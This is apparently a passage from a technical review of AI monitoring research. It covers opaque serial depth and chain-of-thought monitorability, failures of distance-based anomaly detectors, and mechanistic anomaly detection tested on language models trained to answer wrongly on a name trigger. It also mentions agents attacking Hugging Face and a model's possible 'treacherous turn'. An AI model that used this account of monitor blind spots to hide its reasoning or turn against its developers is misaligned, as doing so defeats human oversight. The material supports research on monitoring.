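2. It consists only of tokens that got their meaning in this way. Invented symbols, vectors and mixtures of several tokens don't qualify.
3. The developers haven't modified the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

They also note that these conditions rule out sending gradients back through the tokens during training. Gradients would adjust the tokens to suit the next layer, regardless of what the tokens mean to a reader.

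The third condition excludes a case that might otherwise pass, in which a developer uses a natural language autoencoder to turn each final hidden state into a paragraph and then back into a vector for the next step. A monitor would see ordinary sentences, but the words could take on different meanings, as with any such autoencoder.

By design, the rule does not account for whether the finished model's text makes sense. Reinforcement learning, distillation from another model and penalties for long reasoning all leave the depth unchanged, even if they turn the chain of thought into gibberish. This is a large omission for a measure meant to help monitors, but it lets a company calculate the depth from its plans before it trains anything.

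For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, hidden states of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

With 64 layers, 4,096 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this comes to $64 \times (48 + 17 + 17) = 5{,}248$. Their circuits treat any operation on two 32-bit numbers as a single step, so their counts are lower than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 1,954 by one method and 4,490 by the other, so depths are comparable only if they come from the same method.

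### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, a Google model based on Gemma 4 26B, shows how much the choice of readable points can matter. It writes a whole block of tokens at once, starting with random tokens and revising them all together in up to 48 steps. Each step passes on the current tokens and one extra vector per position. This vector is an average of the starting vectors of every possible token, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. It can therefore represent a mix such as "probably Italy, perhaps Spain", which a single token can't.

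Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the depth under both assumptions:

| Model | Upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between steps unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last figure assumes all 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make it about 7 to 10 times as deep as Gemma 4.

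To find out which assumption fits better, Engels and colleagues restricted the extra vectors to a few tokens per position. The model did as well as before on coding, maths and science tests when they kept only the eight most probable tokens, or only those with a probability above 3%. They then examined the retained tokens on 800 prompts from real users. With the 3% threshold, most tokens matched or resembled a word that finally appeared at that position or nearby. With the eight most probable tokens, many were hard to interpret, because late in the process the model often gives nearly all the probability to its first choice and the other seven are fairly arbitrary.

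The restriction shows that these tasks need nothing beyond a few tokens per position, but the unrestricted vectors may still contain something else. Still, in tests by Engels and colleagues, a monitor could learn about as much from DiffusionGemma's text as from Gemma 4's. They warn that a different design, or much more training on outcomes alone, could make such vectors less readable.

Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless count DiffusionGemma as a model with high depth, because its extra vectors fail their second condition. Even the restricted version would probably fail, since it passes on a mixture of up to eight tokens. Engels and colleagues judge a finished model by experiment, whereas the fixed rule has to work before there is a model to test. The experiments are the better guide for DiffusionGemma, but a company deciding whether to train a much larger successor doesn't yet have experiments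 on that successor.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

An ordinary transformer discards its final hidden state once it has chosen a token. The design that Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* keeps it. The model still emits a token at each step, but its next input combines the token's starting vector $e_t$ with the previous final state $h_{t-1}$:

$$W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

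$W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each entry passes through. Unlike Coconut, this model still generates ordinary text and sends the vectors along with it.

These vectors have the same effect as the extra wires in the tiny network. A monitor can read every token, but one path avoids them all. By the formula above, one pass through the 24-layer model that Wang and colleagues trained has a depth of roughly 1,800, so the longest opaque path after 1,000 generated tokens has about 1.8 million steps. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps by Sheffield and colleagues' count.

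Wang and colleagues correctly note that their design doesn't increase the overall depth of generating a text, which also grows with layers times tokens in an ordinary transformer. But in an ordinary transformer, this long chain of computation passes through every written token. They acknowledge that their model does more unwritten computation between reasoning steps, which makes it harder to monitor.

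Their experiments also suggest that this particular model makes little use of the long path. They took four finished maths solutions, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the keys and values the model had stored while writing them. They ran the whole text through the network three times, rather than one token at a time, and fed the states from each run into the next. This reproduced the stored values with an error of about 1.2% and gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. Three passes have a depth of about 5,300 steps, compared with about 750,000 for the nominal path through 420 tokens. If three passes come so close, the model probably isn't carrying out long chains of hidden reasoning, although a model trained to do so might.

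The design is attractive to developers because it adds less than 1% to the computation needed to generate each token. In a version trained on 200 billion tokens and then trained to follow instructions, the hidden feedback raised accuracy on GSM8K from 64.5% to 67.9%. Before the instruction training, the model also tended to write shorter reasoning on maths problems when the feedback was on. This effect was weaker afterwards, perhaps because the instruction examples included fully written reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested only models with about a billion parameters.

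### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Kahn (2026) collected the first reactions in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the step potentially reckless. He noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack the company Hugging Face in July.

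A looped transformer emits a token after its last loop, so it can write out its reasoning like any other model. Kahn's article mistakenly describes the final answer as the model's only output in natural language, and some of the alarm rested on this misunderstanding.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder, for reasons that didn't depend on architectural changes. He said OpenAI would share more about Astra's design later.

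This statement doesn't confirm that Astra loops, because an ordinary transformer with more layers would fit it equally well. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping. That would confirm that Astra loops, but he is paraphrasing them. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a blog post published the day after the report, attributes the remark about limits to The Information's article. So the evidence for looping comes from press reports, while the limit on depth is OpenAI's own claim, which outsiders can't check.

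The claim also leaves Astra's depth uncertain, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues think the company's best models before Astra may have been as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors. They estimate that ordinary scaling doubles depth only every three to four years.

"Depth" could also refer to either one token or a whole text. The distinction usually makes no difference for a looped model, because each loop reads only what the same loop produced at earlier positions. But the paper that introduced Huginn also describes a way to save memory by having loops share their stored keys and values. An early loop at one token can then read what a late loop wrote at the previous token, so results can pass from late loops to early ones without going through the text. According to Sheffield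 and colleagues, opaque depth in this variant grows with the number of tokens. Nothing public indicates that Astra works this way, but a per-token limit on depth wouldn't rule it out.

Defenders of looping reply that only the number of steps matters, not whether layers are reused. A 32-layer block run twice has the same depth as 64 separate layers (or 5,248 in the example above), and there is no obvious reason it should be harder to monitor. The blog post's author agrees and suspects the looped model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because sharing parameters restricts what it can do.

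Critics mostly worry about future models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Pachocki's statement is compatible with a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now but could easily turn up. Adding layers makes training slower and more expensive, and developers can't add them while the model is in use. But a looped model can do most of its training with few loops and perhaps run with more later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, added that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

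Being able to increase the number of loops is more worrying if the extra loops help. Huginn's accuracy on maths without written steps stopped improving at 32 loops, and Ouro uses only four. In models whose internal states settle, further loops change little, so the formal depth overstates the useful computation. The largest looped model in the blog post's survey of published work has 20 billion parameters and uses two loops. However, the blogger had an AI model write that survey and hadn't read most of the papers. None of this evidence comes from models of Astra's size.

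### What models solve without writing anything down

A more direct way to test how much a model can do between readable points is to forbid written reasoning and see which problems it still solves. The newsletter Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task this way were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved half of the tasks, Astra would solve about 90%. The newsletter also quotes OpenAI's own documentation, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models.

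One possible explanation for this, despite a depth close to GPT-4's, is that depth sets only an upper limit on what a network can do in one pass. Better training can teach a network to do more within the same number of steps, and a more capable model also needs to write less down. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause of Astra's decline unclear, but think greater depth could be an important part of it.

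Another possibility is that a factor of two is not small. The author of the blog post took part in a study of how long a task models can complete without written reasoning, with length measured by the time a person needs. In open models, 1.3 times as many layers went along with tasks twice as long. If that relation held exactly, twice as many layers would mean

$$2^{\,\ln 2 / \ln 1.3} \approx 6$$

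times as long. The author isn't confident in the figure, because the models differed in other ways too, and expects repeated layers to help less than new ones. But the estimate is a reason not to treat "within a factor of two" as "about the same".

Researchers have not agreed on how much serial depth is too much. Fabien Roger, a safety researcher, once proposed 100,000 serial operations without text as the point where a model no longer relies mainly on text. By his count, a pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that size could loop 250 times before reaching that threshold. After consulting experts on circuit complexity, Geoffrey Irving objects that a limit on depth guarantees very little unless it is extremely low, and he calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound".

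The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model could hide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeats a small normalisation procedure so often that it accounts for 12,200 steps of depth. Each run of the procedure works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better measure might weight each path by the amount of computation along it. The bounds for the Gemma 4 family also don't follow model size, since the 26-billion-parameter model has a bound of 21,235 and the 31-billion-parameter model has one of 13,750.

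Tests without written reasoning also have weaknesses. Testers can underestimate a model because it may perform below its ability when told to answer at once. If they first train it on similar tasks, they may teach it abilities it didn't have. And the tests require a model that already exists. Depth is therefore more useful for spotting a large change in design, such as hidden states that pass from token to token, than for ranking models whose depths differ by a factor of two.

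### Proposals to make companies report depth

Redwood Research, the safety organisation where Sheffield and colleagues developed their definition, published *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), which asks AI companies to regularly publish the opaque serial depth of their models. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that only company staff use. To keep designs confidential, a company could state its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, using the same method to calculate both. Outside evaluators would verify the figure, if necessary by interviewing employees instead of examining the architecture.

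Besides depth, companies would report whether their models exchange hidden states with one another or store them as memories, and how performance without written reasoning changes relative to overall performance. Outside experts would run their own tests of how well monitors can use the chain of thought. Each company would publish a policy on how it weighs performance against monitoring when choosing an architecture.

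Three former OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, wrote in an open letter described by Understanding AI that companies that rely on monitoring for safety should not go ahead with developments that weaken it further. OpenAI had dismissed the three around the start of October. Korbak believes the reason was his warnings about monitoring, while OpenAI maintains that the three mishandled sensitive information. In September, Korbak and Balesni had made public statements similar to Pachocki's about Astra's depth. Those statements are consistent with the letter, because a model can stay within the present limit while its successors exceed it.

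## When an unusual input looks ordinary inside the network

People who build a monitor often have many examples of ordinary inputs but none of the unusual ones they worry about, so they can't train a probe to tell the two apart. They can still work out where the hidden states of ordinary inputs lie and flag any input whose state is far from them. This works only if unusual inputs produce hidden states far from the ordinary ones, and standard training doesn't ensure that.

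### Measuring distance from trusted data

The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. The developers run the network on trusted inputs, record the hidden state $z$ at one layer, and compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the numbers in the state vary and how they vary together. The squared distance of a new state is

$$d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

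If the numbers are uncorrelated, the formula divides each squared deviation by that number's variance and adds up the results. Suppose a state consists of two numbers with a mean of zero and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The state $(10, 0)$ then has a distance of 1 and the state $(0, 1)$ a distance of 10, although $(0, 1)$ is much closer to the mean in Euclidean distance. The developers can set the alarm threshold from trusted data alone, for example so that 99% of trusted inputs stay below it.

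*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies this to a guardrail, a language model that sorts prompts into safe and unsafe ones. It represents each prompt by the average of its tokens' hidden states after the second-to-last layer. It then computes the mean of these averages for safe training prompts and for unsafe ones, and flags a new prompt whose average is far from both means.

Averaging over tokens can hide what is unusual about an input. If the token states of a familiar text are 1 and −1 and those of an unfamiliar text are 5 and −5, both averages are zero. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes this failure and proposes replacing the plain average with a form of attention. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which detects failures in robot-control models, computes the distance separately at each position and uses the largest one.

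### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to hidden states that familiar inputs also produce. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers and the network keeps only the first. The inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 100)$ then produce the same hidden state, even if 100 is far outside the familiar range for the second number. A monitor that reads only this state cannot tell the two inputs apart, whatever distance measure it uses.

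van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, show how training can cause this. In their example, both numbers usually lie within a few units of zero and the correct label depends only on the sign of the first. The best classifier ignores the second number, so nothing in training rewards the network for keeping it. Whether an input such as $(1, 1000)$ should trigger an alarm depends on what the second number means. If it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about it. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the network is right to ignore it. The training labels are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which differences the network should preserve.

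### Why injectivity doesn't prevent near-collapse

Language models almost surely give different prompts different hidden states, but this doesn't guarantee any minimum distance between those states. Because a detector works with distances, feature collapse can still be a problem.

Suppose the network keeps both numbers but passes the second through the tanh function:

$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (x_1, \tanh x_2)$$

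This mapping is injective. If both numbers in familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution, the second number in the state has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.63. The input $(1, 100)$ produces $(1, 1)$ to more than eighty decimal places, and the familiar input $(1, 3)$ produces $(1, 0.995)$. The Mahalanobis distance of $(1, 1)$ is about 1.9, so no sensible threshold would flag it, even though the second number in the input was a hundred standard deviations from its mean.

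The Mahalanobis distance can compensate for some shrinking. If the network stored $0.0001\,x_2$ instead, an input of 100 would become 0.01, but the standard deviation would also shrink to 0.0001, so the distance in that direction would still be 100. But developers commonly add a small constant to the variances to make inverting $\Sigma$ reliable. A constant of 0.001 would reduce the distance from 100 to about 0.3.

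Networks designed to be invertible haven't solved the problem in practice. Van Amersfoort and colleagues tried basing their detector on one. It worked on a toy two-dimensional dataset, but they could not get both good accuracy and good detection on larger problems. Postels, Segu and colleagues also note in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022) that invertible networks can still fail on unfamiliar data.

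### A condition on distances

A network that preserves distances has to satisfy a stronger condition than injectivity. Let $h(x)$ be the hidden state for input $x$. The network is bi-Lipschitz if there are constants $0 < L_1 \le L_2$ such that, for every pair of inputs,

$$L_1 \lVert x - y\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(y)\rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - y\rVert$$

The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops tiny, irrelevant changes to the input from moving the state far. In the tanh example, the inputs $(1, 3)$ and $(1, 100)$ are 97 apart and their states about 0.005 apart, so $L_1$ could be at most 0.00005, and larger inputs push it towards zero. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (Kinoshita and Toyoizumi, 2024) points out that the lower bound also determines how stable the inverse is. If $L_1$ is 0.01, an error of 0.001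 in the state can correspond to an error of 0.1 in the reconstructed input.

For a residual layer, which adds its result to its input, the two bounds follow from a short calculation. Let $h(x) = x + f(x)$, and suppose the branch $f$ has a Lipschitz constant $c$ below 1:

$$\lVert f(x) - f(y)\rVert \le c\,\lVert x - y\rVert$$

The difference between two outputs is

$$h(x) - h(y) = (x - y) + (f(x) - f(y))$$

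By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the two lengths and at least their difference. Therefore

$$(1-c)\,\lVert x-y\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x)-h(y)\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

At worst, the branch cancels a fraction $c$ of the distance or adds the same fraction to it.

With several layers, the factors multiply. For $c = 0.1$ and 48 layers, they are

$$0.9^{48} \approx 0.006 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.1^{48} \approx 97$$

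An unfamiliar input that starts 10 units from the nearest familiar one could end up as close as 0.06 units or as far as 970. To guarantee that every distance stays at least half its original size after 48 layers, $c$ would have to be no more than about 0.014, and each layer could then hardly change its input. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) warn that bounds this strict push layers towards passing their input through unchanged. They also note that many networks reduce the number of dimensions, which makes it impossible to preserve every distance.

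The condition also depends on how one measures the distance between inputs. Liu and colleagues want a measure that reflects differences in meaning, but the bounds used in practice mostly refer to the ordinary distance between vectors, which for images means differences between pixels. Shifting a photograph slightly to one side can change nearly every pixel, while adding a small but dangerous object to the road changes only a few. A network that preserved pixel distances perfectly could therefore treat the shifted photograph as more unusual than the one with the object.

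### DUQ, SNGP and DDU

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups tried to build image classifiers that roughly satisfy this condition. DUQ, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, represents each class by a centre and measures how far an input's state is from the nearest one. During training, a penalty keeps the gradient of the class scores close to a target size:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \Big\rVert^2 - 1\right)^2$$

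$K_c$ is the score for class $c$, which falls as the state moves away from that class's centre, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Penalizing only large gradients wouldn't stop the network from mapping every input to the same state, because the gradient would then be zero.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained DUQ on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether it could recognise photographs of house numbers from SVHN as unfamiliar. The penalty raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary classifier reached an AUROC of 0.906, better than DUQ without the penalty. They suspect that pulling varied images towards a single centre encourages collapse. They also call their explanation of the penalty speculative, because the penalty constrains sensitivity in only one direction at each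 input, and the network could still collapse the others.

SNGP, from Liu and colleagues, limits the Lipschitz constant of each residual branch directly with spectral normalisation, which rescales a weight matrix to cap how much it can stretch any vector. It also replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

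In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues asked whether the special output layers were necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. After training, it fits one Gaussian to the states of each class and treats inputs with a low density under these Gaussians as unfamiliar. This is close to the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues (2018), except that DDU also shapes the network's states during training. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over 25 runs.

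| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, output uncertainty | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Five separately trained networks, combined | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet contain photographs of everyday things, so they are harder than house numbers to distinguish from CIFAR-10. DDU did about as well as five networks while running only one. But its lead over an ordinary classifier was at most 3.4 points, and DUQ did worse than the ordinary classifier on all three tests.

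*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) tested which parts of these designs matter by comparing networks with no constraint, with residual connections only, and with residual connections plus a Lipschitz limit. The full constraint reduced collapse, but most of the reduction came from the residual connections. Detection improved on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but not significantly on CIFAR-100 or a set of medical images.

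The constraint also made classifiers less accurate when the inputs changed. For example, a network trained on ordinary handwritten digits and required to preserve colour did worse on coloured digits. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that features irrelevant to the task can introduce misleading correlations.

Pretraining had a larger effect. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, one detector scored 80.0 when the network had no pretraining and 90.2 when it had pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. A network that has learned to distinguish many kinds of things is less likely to discard what makes an input unusual. Large language models have very broad pretraining and residual connections, so they may already have most of what helped in these experiments, though neither guarantees a minimum distance between their internal states.

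### Newer results on images

Broad pretraining hasn't made distance-based detection reliable. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) tested Mahalanobis detectors on a wide range of pretrained vision models, with ImageNet as the familiar data and five other image collections as the unfamiliar, or "out of distribution" (OOD), data. Detection thresholds were set to classify 95% of one group correctly. The paper's own version of the detector, adapted to each model, then misclassified 25.3% of the other group with a large vision transformer that had extra pretraining, and 45.5% with a smaller one trained on ImageNet alone.

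A more accurate classifier often wasn't better at detecting unusual inputs, even when its accuracy was more than ten percentage points higher. Using an input's distance to the nearest class minus its distance to the data as a whole improved detection in most cases, and helped most with pretrained models that had received no further training on ImageNet.

Janiak and colleagues also examined which directions of the hidden state contribute to detection. In one model, the best results came mainly from directions in which familiar states hardly vary. A developer who saved space by storing only the main directions, those in which familiar states vary most, would lose this signal. In other models, a few of the main directions were nearly enough.

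The length of the hidden state matters too. Janiak and colleagues divided each state $z$ by a power of its length:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert^\beta}$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the state unchanged, and setting $\beta = 1$ gives all states the same length. The best value varied between models and datasets, but Janiak and colleagues could usually improve on both settings by choosing $\beta$ from familiar data alone. Their rule uses how many directions the states vary in locally and how tightly each class clusters.

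*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that adding a training term that pulls states into tight clusters around their class centres makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. This fits what van Amersfoort and colleagues suspected about DUQ without its penalty.

### When unfamiliar text looks more ordinary than familiar text

A detector can fail even when the hidden states contain usable information about the difference between unusual and ordinary inputs. Saghir (2026) demonstrated this in *Useful Features, Backward Scores* with Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. He used nine numbers to summarise how the model's hidden states for each text changed from layer to layer. He then used these numbers to compute each text's Mahalanobis-type distance from a few hundred reference texts. When the reference texts were non-toxic messages, for example, he tested whether toxic messages had larger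 distances.

On held-out data from a hate speech collection, the distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, below the 0.5 of random guessing, so toxic messages tended to look more ordinary than non-toxic ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached a modest 0.644 with the same nine numbers, which shows that they contained information the distance score didn't use.

The reversal happens because the average squared distance of a group has two parts:

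$$\text{average } d^2 = \text{distance of the group's centre}^2 + \text{spread around that centre}$$

Suppose a single feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in familiar texts, so their average squared distance from that mean is 1. If toxic texts have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, their average squared distance from the familiar mean is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Most of the individual toxic texts are closer to the familiar mean even though their centre is farther away. Saghir found this pattern in both of his toxicity datasets. When he artificially gave the toxic texts the same spread as the familiar ones, the AUROC for hate speech rose to 0.545. The same adjustment lowered the AUROC for spam from 0.742 to 0.636, because spam was more spread out than ordinary messages and that had helped the detector.

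Reversing the score wouldn't solve the problem, because spam and toxic messages need opposite rules, and a developer who has only trusted texts can't know which one applies. The direction of the errors stayed the same in 19 of 20 comparisons across five language models, and ironic tweets also looked more ordinary than other tweets (0.435). But all five models had at most 4 billion parameters, and a distance based on the full hidden states might behave differently from one based on nine summary numbers. Although toxic and ironic messages were unlike the reference texts, they are common on the internet, so they were probably not new to the models.

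Text length can make a detector look much better than it is. A different detector that Saghir adapted from earlier work had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, but only 0.530 when he compared messages of similar length. It had mostly detected length, which a monitor can measure without access to hidden states.

### Whether re-injection helps detection

Input re-injection could help a detector because it supplies the differences between inputs again in every loop. For loops that settle, one can work out a minimum distance. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the encodings of two inputs, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ the states at which the loop settles. Assume that for a fixed input, the loop is contracting with a factor $\kappa < 1$. Assume also that from the same starting state, the two inputs lead to results at least $m$ times as far apart as their encodings. The triangle inequality then gives

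$$\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert \ge m\,\lVert e_1 - e_2\rVert - \kappa\,\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert$$

and therefore

$$\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert \ge \frac{m}{1+\kappa}\,\lVert e_1 - e_2\rVert$$

This bound doesn't depend on the number of loops. With $m = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, at least two thirds of the distance remains however long the loop runs. In a contracting loop without re-injection, the distance shrinks with every loop.

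But ordinary training doesn't keep $m$ above zero, because the block may ignore whatever makes an input unusual. The separate layers before the loop may also have discarded that information, and then every loop receives the same incomplete encoding.

An architecture can guarantee such a bound by design. The network that Kinoshita and Toyoizumi propose is bi-Lipschitz as a whole, with constants that the developer chooses. Its main calculation amounts to repeating the following update until the state settles:

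$$z \leftarrow z + x - \nabla F(z)$$

Here $F$ is a learned, strongly convex function. The input $x$ enters every repetition, and the state settles where $\nabla F(z) = x$, so different inputs must lead to different states. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi report that their network improves on earlier methods at estimating uncertainty. Their design shows that re-injection is compatible with a distance guarantee, but the guarantee comes mostly from the restrictions on $F$, which language models don't have.

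No published experiment appears to have tested whether re-injection makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect from hidden states. Huang and colleagues trained matched models with and without re-injection, which would suit such a test well, but they measured only task performance. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* did use unfamiliar test data, but measured how accurately the models answered. On its newer models, the only clear effects of re-injection on this data were losses of 1.54 and 1.39 points.

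A direct test would fit the same detector to the final states of both models in a matched pair and compare how well it recognises unfamiliar texts of similar length. As with probes, the test should also run the detector on the encoding $e$ alone, because only an improvement over that result would count in favour of re-injection.

*Bypass Observation* (2026), a conceptual proposal without experiments, suggests that a monitor for looped models could also raise an alert when the state keeps oscillating or never settles. Developers would first have to establish what is normal for their model. Ouro's states keep drifting even on ordinary maths problems, and in Huginn the number of loops before a state settles varies from token to token, so a fixed limit could produce many false alarms.

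## Detecting that an answer was produced in an unusual way

In the vault example, the model predicts the same camera images on the day of the robbery as on any other day, but for a different reason. In November 2022, ARC proposed looking for that difference directly, an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. It starts from cases in which people trust both the model's outputs and how it produced them, and is used to check whether the model produced a new output the same way.

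Let $f(x)$ be some property of the output for input $x$, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted inputs, $f$ varies around an average $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the detector has to estimate how much of the deviation

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation on the trusted inputs. A detector of unusual inputs looks only at whether $x^*$ itself is strange.

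As with other anomaly detectors, nobody has to describe the mechanism, and people can study the flagged cases afterwards. In an interview by Filan (2023), Mark Xu of ARC discussed the hope that such detectors could warn of a "treacherous turn", in which a model that has behaved well begins to act against its developers.

### A circuit with two routes to the same output

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses mechanistic anomaly detection in a chapter on estimating what circuits do. In a small circuit, one can list every reason for an output. Here is an invented one with twelve input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

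$$f = (a \wedge b) \vee (c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_{10})$$

The circuit outputs 1 if $a$ and $b$ are both 1, or if all ten $c$ bits are 1. Of the 4,096 possible inputs, 1,024 have $a = b = 1$, and another three have all the $c$ bits at 1 without $a$ and $b$ both being 1. The circuit therefore outputs 1 for 1,027 inputs, and the common reason, $a = b = 1$, covers 99.7% of them.

Compare two inputs:

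| $a$ | $b$ | $c$ bits | Ones in total | Output | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | nine ones, one zero | 11 | 1 | $a$ and $b$ |
| 0 | 1 | ten ones | 11 | 1 | the $c$ bits |

The two inputs differ only in the reason for the output. They are equally likely and contain the same number of ones, so a detector based on likelihood or on the number of ones would treat them alike.

ARC's proposed procedure can flag the second input without anyone saying which reasons are bad:

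1. Choose a small share $\varepsilon$ that is larger than the share of bad cases in the trusted data, say 1%.
2. Call a set of reasons plausibly good if it explains at least $1 - \varepsilon$ of the trusted cases.
3. For a new output, look for a plausibly good set that doesn't explain it. If there is one, flag the output.

The set containing only the common reason is plausibly good but doesn't explain the second input's output, so the procedure flags that output. It doesn't flag the first input's output, because every plausibly good set has to include the common reason.

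The choice of $\varepsilon$ affects which outputs are flagged. At 0.1%, only the two reasons together would explain enough of the cases, so nothing would be flagged. At 1%, if an output had a thousand equally common, harmless reasons, a set could leave out any ten of them and still count as plausibly good, so every output would trigger an alarm. ARC considers such errors manageable if $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

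Nobody has a list of reasons for a neural network's behaviour to start from. ARC wanted to use a mathematical explanation of the behaviour instead, but it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation" and thought there was a good chance that finding such explanations would prove impossible. Experiments so far have used statistical substitutes for them.

### Language models with a planted quirk

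To test a detector, researchers need a model that produces the same kind of answer in two known ways. ARC suggests some natural cases, such as a model writing that a character screams, which it might do because the character is scared or because the character is excited. But it is hard to confirm which reason led the model to its answer.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built language models that answer questions in two ways. They assembled 12 sets of questions with two possible answers and labelled each question twice, once correctly and once by a faulty rule. For sums, the rule adds one to the first digit of the result, so that 12 + 14 = 36 counts as true. They then trained the models to give the correct answer if the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow the faulty rule if it contained Bob. EleutherAI, the group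 behind the models, points out that Bob always uses the same unreliable method, which sometimes gives the right answer. Training eight base models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each of the 12 sets produced 96 quirky models.

The trusted data were the easiest quarter of the questions, all with Alice's name. Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to predict Alice's answer. For each question, they combined the probes' scores into one vector and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted vectors. The distance therefore reflected how the answer developed through the network. The detector had to give larger distances to Bob's hard questions than to Alice's.

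The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. AUROC was close to 1 on most of the question sets where the models had clearly learned to answer differently for the two names. But every trusted prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could do well just by reacting to any other name.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made that shortcut harder to use. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly for 16 names and to apply the faulty rule for 16 others. The trusted data contained only easy questions and four of the names that call for correct answers. The test data contained hard questions and twelve other names of each kind. When they compared the two designs on Mistral, the extra names made detection harder or no easier on every question set except one.

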